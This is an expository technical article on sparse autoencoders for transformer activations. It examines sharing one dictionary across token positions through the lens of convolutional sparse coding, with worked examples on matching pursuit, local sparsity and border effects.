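# Sharing one sparse dictionary across all token positions of a transformer

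## Transformer activations, sparse dictionaries and the meaning of a shift

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal vectors of a language model as sums of a few learned directions. Interpretability researchers use SAEs because these directions often stand for something a person can name, while the individual coordinates of the vectors rarely do. Each direction is called an atom, and together the atoms form a dictionary. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate vector for each one. Anyone training an SAE must therefore decide whether tokens at different positions, such as the third and the three-hundredth, should share a dictionary. Standard practice is to use one dictionary for all positions.

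### From tokens to vectors

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, takes in $T$ tokens at positions 0 to $T-1$ and turns each into a vector of $d$ numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, keeping one per token. The running vector at a position is called the residual stream because each layer adds to it rather than overwriting it. Pythia-70M, a small open model, has $d = 512$, so a text of 128 tokens yields 128 vectors of 512 numbers at each layer.

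Each layer makes two additions. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, writes them for a single current token; with the position $t$ put in as a subscript they read

$$h_t^{(\ell+1/2)} = h_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_0^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = h_t^{(\ell+1/2)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(h_t^{(\ell+1/2)}\big)$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a feed-forward network that works on one vector at a time, with the same weights at every position. Only attention moves information between positions. It computes a weighted average of vectors derived from the tokens at positions 0 to $t$ and adds it to the vector at $t$. The causal mask sets the weights on all later tokens to zero because the model learns to predict token $t+1$ from the vector at $t$, and attention to later tokens would reveal the answer.

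The vector at position 500 can draw on 501 tokens, while the vector at position 0 can draw on only one token. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) says the first position "attends to nothing but itself" and leaves it out, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens supplies 2,047 training vectors.

Attention has no access to word order except through the mask, so designers supply it in one of two common ways. One is learned absolute position embeddings, which GPT-2 uses. The model learns one vector for each slot of its context window and adds the vector for slot $t$ to the token's embedding before the first layer, so position is an explicit term in the residual stream from the start.

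Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) act inside each attention head and add nothing to the residual stream. They rotate the query and key vectors, whose dot product sets the attention weight, by angles proportional to their positions. For a given query and key, the dot product then depends on the distance between the two tokens, not on their absolute positions.

### The sparse autoencoder

In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) separate two assumptions behind the use of dictionaries here, linearity and sparsity. Linearity means that an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of feature vectors. Sparsity means that only a few of the weights are nonzero, far fewer than $d$. Classical sparse coding finds the weights by solving an optimisation problem for each vector. An SAE computes them in one pass through an encoder, which is fast but approximate.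 When Mendoza-Smith kept his trained decoders fixed and replaced the encoder with a greedy search that picks one atom at a time, the reconstruction error fell by 15 to 25%, but the search was more than a hundred times slower.

For an activation $x$ with $d$ coordinates and a dictionary of $m$ atoms, where $m$ is much larger than $d$, the SAE computes

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f = \sigma(z), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

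*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses this form. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is atom $j$, and $f_j$ is the amount of that atom in the reconstruction. A feature is an atom together with its activation value. Some versions subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ from $x$ before encoding, which is equivalent because $b_{\text{enc}}$ can absorb the extra term.

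The function $\sigma$ decides which features are active. Four versions are in common use:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty: $f_j = \max(z_j, 0)$, and the loss charges $\lambda \sum_j f_j$.
- TopK: for each token, keep the $K$ largest entries of $z$ and set the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK: pool the entries of $z$ for all $B$ tokens in a batch, keep the $B \times K$ largest and set the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU: $f_j = z_j$ if $z_j$ exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_j$, otherwise 0, and the loss charges $\lambda$ for every active feature.

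Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

averaged over tokens, where $S$ is the sum of the activations for the L1 version and the number of active features for JumpReLU. TopK and BatchTopK need no penalty, since the rule itself fixes the count. Several recipes add a further term that revives features which have stopped activating.

The L1 penalty is known to shrink all active features towards zero, because it penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this with TopK and get a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than with ReLU. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, get a similar benefit from thresholds, which remove weak false positives and leave the values above them unchanged. On Gemma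 2 9B, their JumpReLU SAEs reconstruct activations at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs at equal sparsity.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced BatchTopK in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* because TopK gives every token the same number of features, however much there is to describe. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest activations across the whole batch, so whether a feature survives at one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. After training, they switch to a single fixed threshold, the average over batches of the smallest activation that survived. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, an input's features then no longer depend on the rest of the batch. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives that BatchTopK amounts to assuming that the codes of different tokens are independent draws from one distribution.

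None of these formulas contains the token index $t$. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines all its quantities for a single token and drops the index, and most of the literature does the same without comment. This makes it easy to overlook that all positions share the encoder, the atoms, both biases, and whichever of $K$, $\lambda$ and $\theta$ controls sparsity.

### Measuring error and sparsity

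The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}, \qquad \bar{x} = \mathbb{E}[x]$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and an SAE that always outputs the mean activation scores 1. The mean $\bar{x}$ here is a single vector for all positions, and that has a consequence for the comparison of positions. Write $\mu_t$ for the mean activation at position $t$. The denominator then splits into two parts:

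$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu_t \rVert_2^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mu_t - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The second part does not depend on the content of any particular text. If the means differ a lot between positions, an SAE can achieve a fairly good FVU partly by reproducing them.

The sparsity budget is the number of features that an SAE may use on one token. TopK fixes this number exactly. For the other rules, the budget is reported as the mean $L_0$, which is the expected number of non-zero entries of $f$.

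An average budget can be hard to meet. Zhuo and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict the outputs of a model's MLPs from their inputs, on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B with a budget of 360 features per token. JumpReLU got no lower than 452. BatchTopK, extended to pool over layers as well as tokens, used 360 in training but only 289 once fixed thresholds replaced it, and its FVU rose from 26.98% to 29.04%. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the shortfall to rare features. Each feature had its own threshold, estimated only from batches in which that feature fired, which made the thresholds for rare features too high.

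### Pooling and shuffling the positions

The training data for an SAE come from running a language model over many texts and saving the vectors of one layer. Mendoza-Smith defines the result as a multiset, a collection that may contain repeats and has no order:

$$\mathcal{D} = \{\,h_{s,t} \;:\; s = 1, \dots, N,\;\; t = 1, \dots, T\,\}$$

Here $s$ runs over texts and $t$ over positions, counted from 1. Both labels disappear once the vectors are in the collection. Deng and colleagues set up the same problem with a matrix $X$ that has one activation per column. They factorise it as $X = \Phi\alpha + \varepsilon$, where $\Phi$ holds the atoms, $\alpha$ the sparse weights and $\varepsilon$ the error. Their objective is a sum with one term per column, so reordering the columns of $X$ and $\alpha$ together does not change its value.

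In practice, the vectors are shuffled before training because neighbouring tokens in a document resemble each other and make batches unbalanced. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, mixes tokens from different documents in a buffer of 1,000,000 to avoid unstable training. Lieberum and colleagues shuffle in buckets of about the same size and suspect that a perfect shuffle would not help much, though they did not check this systematically. Zhuo and colleagues first pick 512 random tokens from each sequence, then draw batches from a buffer of 163,840.

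Shuffling discards the label $t$ but doesn't change the vector, so any information about position that the transformer has written into $h_{s,t}$ is still there for the SAE to reconstruct.

The main reason to pool token positions is to have enough data. Mendoza-Smith's main experiment uses 210,000 vectors from sequences of 128 tokens for a dictionary of 4,096 atoms. A separate dictionary for each position would have about 1,640 vectors to learn from, fewer than it has atoms. Separate dictionaries would also make it hard to tell whether a feature at token 5 is the same as a feature at token 90, and many uses of SAEs depend on that comparison.

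Pooling also makes each position's weight depend on the length of the training contexts. Gao and colleagues use 64-token contexts, so the first position supplies one vector in 64. With 2,048-token contexts, it would supply one in 2,048. Training on 64-token contexts also provides no examples from positions beyond the 64th.

Few recipes pool the activation vectors from every token. Lieberum and colleagues exclude beginning-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens. Zhuo and colleagues exclude vectors of extreme length, nearly all of which belong to first tokens. The first token often acts as an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its content, and its vector can be very different from all others.

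### Invariance and equivariance

Treating all positions alike sounds like a symmetry under shifts. The literature on signals and images distinguishes two such symmetries, invariance and equivariance, which Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021) define for image networks in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*. For a shift $g$, a function $f$ is invariant if $f(g(x)) = f(x)$, so shifting the input leaves the output unchanged. It is equivariant if $f(g(x)) = g(f(x))$, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount and changes nothing else about it.

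Shifting the signal $(0, 3, 1, 0)$ one place to the right gives $(0, 0, 3, 1)$. The maximum is 3 before and after the shift, so taking the maximum is invariant. Doubling every number gives $(0, 6, 2, 0)$ before the shift and $(0, 0, 6, 2)$ after it. The output shifts with the input, so doubling is equivariant. Multiplying each number by its position, counted from 0, gives $(0, 3, 2, 0)$ before the shift and $(0, 0, 6, 3)$ after it. The second output is neither equal to the first nor a shifted copy of it, so this position-dependent operation is neither invariant nor equivariant.

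Equivariance is also easy to lose by accident. Mouton and colleagues show that a convolution, which slides one small filter along a signal, is equivariant apart from edge effects, but that keeping only every second output destroys the property. In their example, shifting the input by one step changes the output from $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ to $(0, 0, 2, 2)$.

In sparse coding, the word "shift-invariant" is used more loosely. It appears in the title of *On learning with shift-invariant structures* (2018), and *Group Invariant Dictionary Learning* (2020) cites work on "sparse, shift-invariant representations" from as early as 1998. It usually means that the dictionary contains every shifted copy of each atom. For example, if the dictionary holds the pattern $(3, 1)$ at each of the three places where it fits into four numbers, the code for $(0, 3, 1, 0)$ is $(0, 1, 0)$, meaning one copy at the second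 place. The code for the shifted signal $(0, 0, 3, 1)$ is $(0, 0, 1)$. The name refers to the set of atoms, which stays the same under a shift except at the edges. The coding itself is equivariant, because the code shifts with the signal, whereas an invariant code would not record where the pattern was.

When one token is added to the front of a text, every original token moves one position later. The transformer then recomputes the activation vectors with one more token in every context and every position number raised by one, so the vectors may change. If they stayed the same, the features of a shared SAE would move along with the tokens, but sharing a dictionary does not prevent the vectors from changing.

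The statistics appear to vary along a text. For SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction loss was close to zero at the very start of a sequence and rose steeply over the next few tokens. The low loss at the start shows that those tokens differ from later ones, but not that the shared dictionary describes them well.

Sharing a dictionary across positions is justified if activations follow the same distribution at every position, but this condition is stricter than necessary. The same atoms can serve positions 5 and 500 even if features fire at different rates there. Sharing becomes a disadvantage when one position needs atoms that are useless elsewhere, when its activations have a different mean from the one in $b_{\text{dec}}$, or when it needs more or fewer features than the common rule allows. These problems can occur separately, so it may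 be right to share the atoms but not the bias or the feature budget.

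## Convolutional sparse coding: patterns that can start anywhere

Researchers working on sound and images had to decide how a dictionary should treat position long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. They usually cut a long signal into short windows and wrote each window as a sparse sum of atoms. All windows shared one dictionary, but each atom had a fixed place inside the window, so a pattern that began one sample later needed a different atom. Convolutional sparse coding (CSC) instead represents the whole signal with a small set of short atoms, and a copy of any atom can start at any sample.

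The signal 1 2 1 0 0 1 2 1 contains the pattern (1, 2, 1) twice. Splitting it into two windows of four samples gives (1, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2, 1). Neither is a multiple of the other, so a dictionary that describes each window with a single atom needs two atoms. CSC needs only the atom (1, 2, 1), placed at samples 0 and 5.

Windows work less well on longer signals. A pattern of three samples can overlap a window of four at six different offsets. The whole pattern fits at two of them. At the other four, the window's edge cuts through it, leaving pieces such as (0, 0, 1, 2) in one window and (1, 0, 0, 0) in the next. A dictionary with one atom for each offset needs six atoms for one pattern.

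*Coding time-varying signals using sparse, shift-invariant representations* (Lewicki and Sejnowski) describes this problem in recorded speech, where the large oscillations fall at a different place in each window and a window boundary sometimes splits one. Images have the same problem. *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* (Bristow and Lucey, 2014) notes that many of the atoms Olshausen and Field learned in 1996 from small patches of natural images were shifted copies of one another.

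The duplication also makes learning harder. *Group Invariant Dictionary Learning* tests two learners on 1,000 synthetic vectors of 30 numbers, each a sum of a few shifted copies of hidden atoms. The learner that treats all shifts of an atom as one object converged to the true dictionary in about 30 iterations, while an ordinary learner, which has to find every shifted copy separately, had not converged after 100.

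### The model and its objective

A CSC model has $M$ atoms $d_1, \dots, d_M$. Each has a kernel length $L$, the number of consecutive samples that it covers. Every atom comes with a coefficient map $z_m$, a sequence as long as the signal and zero almost everywhere. A nonzero value $z_m[s]$ places a copy of atom $m$ at sample $s$ and sets its size. For a signal $x$ of $N$ samples, the model is

$$x = \sum_{m=1}^{M} d_m * z_m, \qquad x[t] = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{\tau=0}^{L-1} d_m[\tau]\, z_m[t-\tau]$$

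The star denotes convolution, which the second formula writes out. (An SAE shared across token positions corresponds to $L = 1$, with a vector in place of each sample.)

Real signals fit the model only approximately, so the usual objective trades error against sparsity:

$$\min_{d,\,z}\;\; \frac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_{m} d_m * z_m \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{m} \lVert z_m \rVert_1 \qquad \text{subject to } \lVert d_m \rVert_2 \le 1$$

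The second term is the L1 penalty familiar from ReLU SAEs. Without the limit on the atoms' norms, doubling an atom and halving its map would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The objective is convex in either the maps or the atoms when the other is fixed, so any local minimum of either subproblem is also a global one. It is not convex in both together. Algorithms therefore alternate between the two subproblems. This doesn't guarantee the best overall solution, but Bristow and Lucey report that repeated runs end at minima of similar quality.

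Because convolution with a fixed atom is linear, the model can also take the form $x = D\Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ collects all the maps in one long vector and the columns of $D$ are all shifts of all atoms. For the atom (1, 2, 1) and a signal of eight samples, with only whole copies allowed,

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0&0\\ 2&1&0&0&0&0\\ 1&2&1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&2&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&2&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1&2&1\\ 0&0&0&0&1&2\\ 0&0&0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\0\\0\\0\\0\\1 \end{pmatrix}$$

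If copies can start at any of the $N$ samples, $D$ has $N$ rows and $MN$ columns but only $ML$ free parameters. CSC is therefore ordinary sparse coding of the whole signal with a very large, highly constrained dictionary. Papyan, Sulam and Elad (2017), in *Working Locally Thinking Globally*, point out that an unconstrained dictionary for a whole signal would take too much computation to use and far too much data to learn.

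### Matching pursuit, step by step

Szlam, Kavukcuoglu and LeCun (2010), in *Convolutional Matching Pursuit and Dictionary Training*, replace the L1 penalty with a fixed budget of $q$ copies for the whole signal and place them greedily. With atoms of unit length, the procedure is:

1. Set the residual $e$ equal to $x$ and all maps to zero.
2. Compute the inner product of $e$ with every atom at every start, and pick the atom $m$ and start $s$ where its absolute value is largest.
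3. Call that inner product $a$ and add it to $z_m[s]$.
4. Subtract $a$ times the shifted atom from $e$.
5. Return to step 2 until $q$ rounds are complete.

(The published listing computes $a$ from $x$ instead of $e$, apparently a slip, since that would be correct only in the first round.)

For the signal 1 2 1 0 0 1 2 1, the atom scaled to unit length is $(1, 2, 1)/\sqrt{6}$. Its inner products with the signal at starts 0 to 5 are 6, 4, 1, 1, 4 and 6, each divided by $\sqrt{6}$. Starts 0 and 5 tie for the largest. If the algorithm takes start 0, then $a = \sqrt{6}$ and step 4 subtracts exactly (1, 2, 1), which leaves 0 0 0 0 0 1 2 1. The inner products are now 0, 0, 0, 1, 4 and 6, again divided by $\sqrt{6}$. The second round takes start 5 and leaves a residual of zero.

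Step 2 needs to compute all the inner products from scratch only in the first round. After that, subtracting a copy changes the scores only at starts where an atom would overlap the copy, and the size of the change depends only on the offset between them. In the example, each subtraction lowered the scores by 6, 4 and 1 at distances of 0, 1 and 2 samples. One small table of these numbers works for the entire signal. For a dictionary of 8 atoms of 16 × 16 pixels, one of the sizes that Szlam and colleagues trained, the table has 65,536 entries. A table for every pair of shifted atoms on their 64 × 64 images would have more than a billion.

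To learn the atoms, Szlam and colleagues alternate this search with updates to the atoms, one at a time. For each update, they gather the patches wherever the atom is active, correct them for the atom's own contribution and replace the atom with the first principal component of the corrected patches. The error may increase between rounds, and the procedure may not converge to a local minimum, but they report good atoms on image and audio data.

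Most work on CSC uses the convex L1 version and gets its main speed-up from the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves. Convolution in the signal domain becomes multiplication at each frequency, so the least-squares part splits into one small, independent problem per frequency. The L1 penalty doesn't split this way, because it applies to the entries of the maps and not to their frequencies. Bristow and Lucey describe the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which handles this by keeping two copies of the maps. It solves the least-squares part for one copy in the Fourier domain, shrinks every entry of the other towards zero in the signal domain, and repeats the two steps while pulling the copies together. For an image of $P \times Q$ pixels and an atom of $R \times S$, a direct convolution takes on the order of $PQRS$ operations, compared with $PQ\log(PQ)$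 through the Fourier transform.

### From speech to images

Bristow and Lucey trace the idea to Simoncelli and colleagues, who showed in 1992 that wavelets, a standard family of short wave-shaped atoms, handle shifts badly. A signal equal to one of the wavelets needs only one coefficient, but shifting the signal slightly can make nearly all coefficients nonzero.

At the end of the 1990s, Lewicki and Sejnowski applied sparse coding with movable atoms to speech. They used 64 atoms, each a single period of a sine wave, with lengths from 2 to 64 samples. Their algorithm slides each atom along the signal, places copies where the match peaks, fits their amplitudes and discards those that contribute little. The code repeats with each oscillation of the voice. Delaying the speech leaves the relative timing of the copies mostly unchanged, although some small coefficients change.

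They also warned that shift invariance alone does not make a good dictionary, because the atoms must also capture structure. An atom consisting of a single 1 gives a shift-invariant dictionary that can reproduce any signal, but the code is then the signal itself. In the speech experiment, the atoms were fixed sine waves chosen by hand.

Later work learned the atoms and applied the method to other kinds of data. Olshausen (2003), in *Learning Sparse, Overcomplete Representations of Time-Varying Natural Images*, learned moving patterns from films of natural scenes. These patterns resembled the preferred stimuli of motion-selective cells in the visual cortex. Blumensath and Davies (2006), in *Sparse and Shift-Invariant Representations of Music*, used shift-invariant sparse coding to extract structure from musical recordings. Bristow and Lucey credit Grosse and colleagues with combining learned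 atoms, convolution and the L1 penalty in 2007, which gave the objective its present form. From 2010, Zeiler and colleagues stacked several such models for images, so that each layer coded the maps of the layer below.

*Dictionary Learning under Symmetries via Group Representations* (Ghosh, Low and colleagues, 2026) extends the principle beyond shifts by learning dictionaries that are closed under rotations in three dimensions. Rotations form a continuous set, so a dictionary cannot list every rotated copy of an atom as a column. The method works with generalised Fourier coefficients instead.

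### Similar neighbours and local sparsity

Allowing an atom to start at any sample fills the dictionary with near-duplicates, which can mislead matching pursuit. Scaled to unit length, the atom (1, 2, 1) has an inner product of about 0.67 with its own copy one sample later, where 1 would mean they were identical. The signal 0 1 3 3 1 0 is the sum of two copies of this atom, starting at samples 1 and 2 (counting from 0). Matching pursuit picks one of them first, say the copy at sample 1, but gives it a size of 5/3 instead of 1 because the atom also matches part of the other copy. In the second round, the correct start at sample 2 ties with sample 3, where no copy starts.

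The six columns of the matrix above are linearly independent, so a signal built from them has only one code. Two atoms give twelve columns for eight samples, so the columns cannot all be independent. Rey-Otero, Sulam and Elad (2018) note in *Variations on the CSC model* that two atoms are enough for a signal to have infinitely many exact codes, and only sparsity can select one of them.

The classical theory of sparse coding provides a condition under which the sparsest code is unique. It uses the mutual coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length columns of $D$. If a code has fewer than

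$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

nonzero entries, no other code of the same signal is as sparse. Papyan and colleagues show why this says almost nothing about CSC. With many atoms, $\mu$ cannot fall below roughly $1/\sqrt{2L}$, so the condition permits only on the order of $\sqrt{L}$ copies in the whole signal, however long the signal is. An hour of speech would get the same allowance as a second.

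Their solution starts from the observation that two copies at least $L$ samples apart do not overlap. The inner product between them is zero, so neither can stand in for the other, and only crowding within a neighbourhood creates ambiguity. For each window of $L$ samples, they define a stripe $\gamma_i$, which contains the coefficients of every copy that could touch the window. Such a copy can begin at any of $2L-1$ consecutive samples, so a stripe has $(2L-1)M$ entries. They then measure sparsity by the fullest stripe:

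$$\lVert \Gamma \rVert_{0,\infty} = \max_i \lVert \gamma_i \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert \gamma_i \rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero entries in the stripe. If this maximum is below the classical threshold, the code is the sparsest by the same local measure. Two standard algorithms then find it: orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that refits all chosen coefficients in every round, and basis pursuit, which minimises the L1 norm. The permitted number of copies now grows in proportion to the length of the signal.

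The first example passes the local test and fails the global one. For the atom (1, 2, 1), $\mu = 2/3$ and the threshold is 1.25. The code of 1 2 1 0 0 1 2 1 has two nonzero entries, which is too many for the classical condition. But a stripe covers only five consecutive starts, and samples 0 and 5 are too far apart to share one, so the fullest stripe has a single nonzero entry. (The theorem joins the end of the signal to its beginning, so this count requires two zeros after the last sample.)

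Papyan and colleagues also tested the theory on signals of 640 samples, using two atoms of 64 samples each, designed to have a low coherence of 0.09. At that coherence, the guarantee covers up to six copies per stripe. Both algorithms recovered the true codes well beyond that number, so the bound is far from tight. However, these atoms were unusually easy to tell apart, and learned atoms may be harder to distinguish.

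The ordinary objective doesn't control local sparsity, because its L1 penalty adds up coefficients over the entire signal. Rey-Otero and colleagues coded a photograph with 64 fixed atoms of 8 × 8 pixels and found that one atom, a patch of constant brightness, accounted for most of the code. About 70% of locations had no atom. Coding every overlapping patch separately, to the same overall accuracy, used a much more varied set of atoms. Relying on so few atoms also hurts dictionary learning, since atoms that rarely appear in the code receive few updates. Rey-Otero and colleagues propose penalising the largest L1 norm of any stripe instead of the total. The two penalties differ much as BatchTopK's pooled budget differs from TopK's limit per token.

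### The same patterns everywhere, except at the borders

CSC assumes that the same patterns can occur anywhere in the signal. It uses the same atoms at every starting position, with the same penalty $\lambda$ for using one. Bristow and Lucey justify this for natural images by noting that the covariance of two pixels depends on the distance between them and not on where in the image they are. A similar argument applies to recorded sound, since recordings usually start at an arbitrary moment.

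The assumption fits less well when the data have a fixed layout. One of the datasets that Szlam and colleagues used consists of photographs with the face in the centre. The eyes appear at roughly the same height in each photograph, but a CSC model applies the same penalty to an eye in its usual place as to one on the chin. The model can still describe the photographs well, but it gains nothing from their layout. A dictionary with atoms or penalties that vary by position could use the layout, but would need more parameters. *Group Invariant Dictionary Learning* reports that building in the symmetry helps most when there are few examples, or when the examples do not show the full range of shifts.

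Even when the data suit the assumption, it fails at the ends of the signal, because a pattern that starts too late does not fit. In a signal with samples 0 to 7, a copy of (1, 2, 1) that starts at sample 7 has room for only its first value. The Fourier methods described above wrap the remaining 2 and 1 around to samples 0 and 1. This treats all starting positions the same, but it also makes the last sample a neighbour of the first, which is wrong for nearly all real signals.

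A common remedy is to let atoms extend past both ends of the signal and ignore the parts outside. *Convolutional Dictionary Learning via Local Processing* (2017) builds the dictionary for a longer signal and crops the dictionary's first and last $L-1$ rows. *A Local Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for the Convolutional Sparse Coding Model* (2018) pads the signal with $L-1$ extra elements at its boundaries before coding, then crops the reconstruction and the maps. Another option is to extend the signal with its mirror image, which avoids the jump that wrapping creates.

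Values outside the border can affect the solution inside it even when errors outside are ignored. Wohlberg and Rodríguez (2017), in *Convolutional Sparse Coding*, padded a test image with zeros and used a mask so that errors in the padding did not count. After 500 iterations the reconstruction was accurate up to the border, but the smooth component faded before reaching it, and the atoms meant for edges made up the difference. The mask left the smooth component outside the image undetermined, so the zeros the algorithm started from persisted there and the solution near the border converged very slowly. When the algorithm started from a mirrored extension of the image instead, the artefact was no longer visible after 100 iterations. In a deblurring task, the same change raised the reconstruction quality from 29.90 to 30.41 decibels.

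Border effects can also reach far into a signal. Rey-Otero and colleagues coded two crops of one image, offset vertically by 4 pixels. If the coding were equivariant, shifting one code back by 4 pixels would make the two agree wherever the crops overlap. Instead they differed across the image, most visibly in smooth regions, where many arrangements of overlapping copies fit almost equally well and the position of the border influences which one is selected. Subtracting the local mean and normalising the contrast before coding, as many practitioners do, weakens the effect but does not remove it.

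## The shared token dictionary as a convolution of length one

The CSC examples so far had one number per sample, but a transformer produces $d$ numbers per token. Brain recordings also have many numbers per time step, one from each sensor around the head. *Multivariate Convolutional Sparse Coding for Electromagnetic Brain Signals* (Dupré La Tour, Moreau and colleagues, 2018) adapts CSC to such recordings by treating each sensor as a channel. An SAE with one dictionary for all token positions reconstructs activations in the same way as this model does with $d$ channels and a kernel length of 1.

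### One column per token

Place the activation vectors of one text side by side in a matrix $X$ with $d$ rows and $T$ columns, so that column $t$ is the vector at position $t$. In multichannel CSC, atom $j$ is a matrix $D_j$ with $d$ rows and $L$ columns. Its coefficient map $f_j$ is still a single sequence of numbers, and a nonzero $f_j[s]$ places a copy of the whole matrix at columns $s$ to $s+L-1$. The reconstruction of column $t$ is

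$$\hat{X}[t] = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sum_{\tau=0}^{L-1} D_j[\tau]\, f_j[t-\tau]$$

If $L = 1$, then $\tau$ can only be 0, and the inner sum has a single term:

$$\hat{X}[t] = \sum_{j=1}^{m} D_j[0]\, f_j[t]$$

Each atom is now one vector of $d$ numbers. If we put these vectors in the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the maps in the rows of a matrix $F$, the formula becomes $\hat{X} = W_{\text{dec}}F$. This is the SAE's decoder applied to all tokens at once, except that the SAE also adds $b_{\text{dec}}$ to every column. Adding $b_{\text{dec}}$ is equivalent to including one more atom whose map equals 1 everywhere.

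For two channels, four tokens and two atoms, an exact reconstruction might be

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&4&0\\1&3&3&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2&0\\0&3&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The atom (2, 1) occurs at tokens 0 and 2, and the atom (0, 1) at tokens 1 and 2.

The objectives also match, since Dupré La Tour and colleagues require non-negative coefficients and penalise their sum, as a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty does. In one version of their model, each atom is a pattern over the sensors multiplied by a waveform over time. With $L = 1$ the waveform is a single number, so an SAE atom corresponds to the sensor pattern alone.

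A kernel length of 1 would be useless on a single-channel signal, because every atom would be a single number and the code would be a rescaled copy of the signal. Lewicki and Sejnowski warned about this problem. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) shows a convolutional autoencoder for images that learned such "useless delta functions" as its filters. SAE atoms can still capture structure with a kernel length of 1 because each describes a pattern across the $d$ coordinates of one vector.

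The encoder is also a convolution of length 1, since it applies the same linear map to each column. A transformer's feed-forward layer consists of a linear map, a ReLU and a second linear map, and *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, describes it as "two convolutions with kernel size 1". A ReLU SAE has the same form, usually with a much wider hidden layer. *SqueezeBERT* (2020) points out that the layers that compute queries, keys and values are also equivalent to convolutions of length 1.

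The encoder and decoder don't need the same kernel length. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies an image model using an encoder that reads a neighbourhood of $K \times K$ positions, while each decoder atom still covers one position. Setting $K = 1$ gives the standard SAE encoder.

### What a kernel length of 1 leaves out

Like convolutional sparse coding (CSC), a shared SAE uses the same atoms at every position and gives each position its own code. Each SAE atom covers only one token, so copies at different tokens never overlap, whereas copies of a longer kernel can.

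In CSC, overlap makes coefficients at nearby samples depend on one another. Dupré La Tour and colleagues update one coefficient at a time, and in a speed test with 8 atoms of 128 samples, one update could affect about 2,040 coefficients ($8 \times 255$). With $L = 1$, it could affect only the other seven at the same sample. Encoding a text therefore splits into $T$ separate problems, one per token, and the SAE can ignore neighbouring vectors without loss when it computes a code. The coefficients of different atoms at the same token still depend on one another, since there are more atoms than dimensions.

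The local sparsity measure of Papyan and colleagues also becomes simpler, because each stripe is now the code of one token. The measure is then the largest number of features active on any token, which is the number TopK limits. Borders no longer cause problems either, because no atom extends past the last token.

According to Bristow and Lucey, ordinary sparse coding differs fundamentally from convolutional sparse coding (CSC) because it reconstructs each sample in isolation. At $L = 1$, CSC also does this and becomes ordinary sparse coding of the columns of $X$. The only remaining difference may be the scope of the sparsity limit. Szlam and colleagues limit the number of atoms per column in the ordinary problem, as TopK does, but limit the total across the whole signal in the convolutional one.

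With a kernel length of 1, any reordering of the columns reorders the codes in the same way, whereas convolution in general guarantees this only for shifts. Shuffling the training data therefore doesn't harm an SAE, but it would prevent any method from learning a two-token atom, because the atom's two halves would no longer be next to each other.

### Moving the columns and moving the text

"Shift" can refer to two different operations here. One moves the columns of $X$ after the transformer has computed them. Moving the columns of the example one place to the right, with zeros in the empty first column, gives

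$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0&4\\0&1&3&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&2\\0&0&3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the activation columns are reordered, their codes are reordered in the same way. This is true of any shared SAE, even an untrained one, so we can't learn anything about the language model from it.

The other operation shifts the text inside the context window before the transformer runs. Let $A(w)$ be the activation matrix of a text $w$, $E$ the encoder and $S$ a shift. The encoder always satisfies $E(SX) = S\,E(X)$. But for the codes to shift with the text in general, the transformer would also have to satisfy $A(Sw) = S\,A(w)$ for the original tokens.

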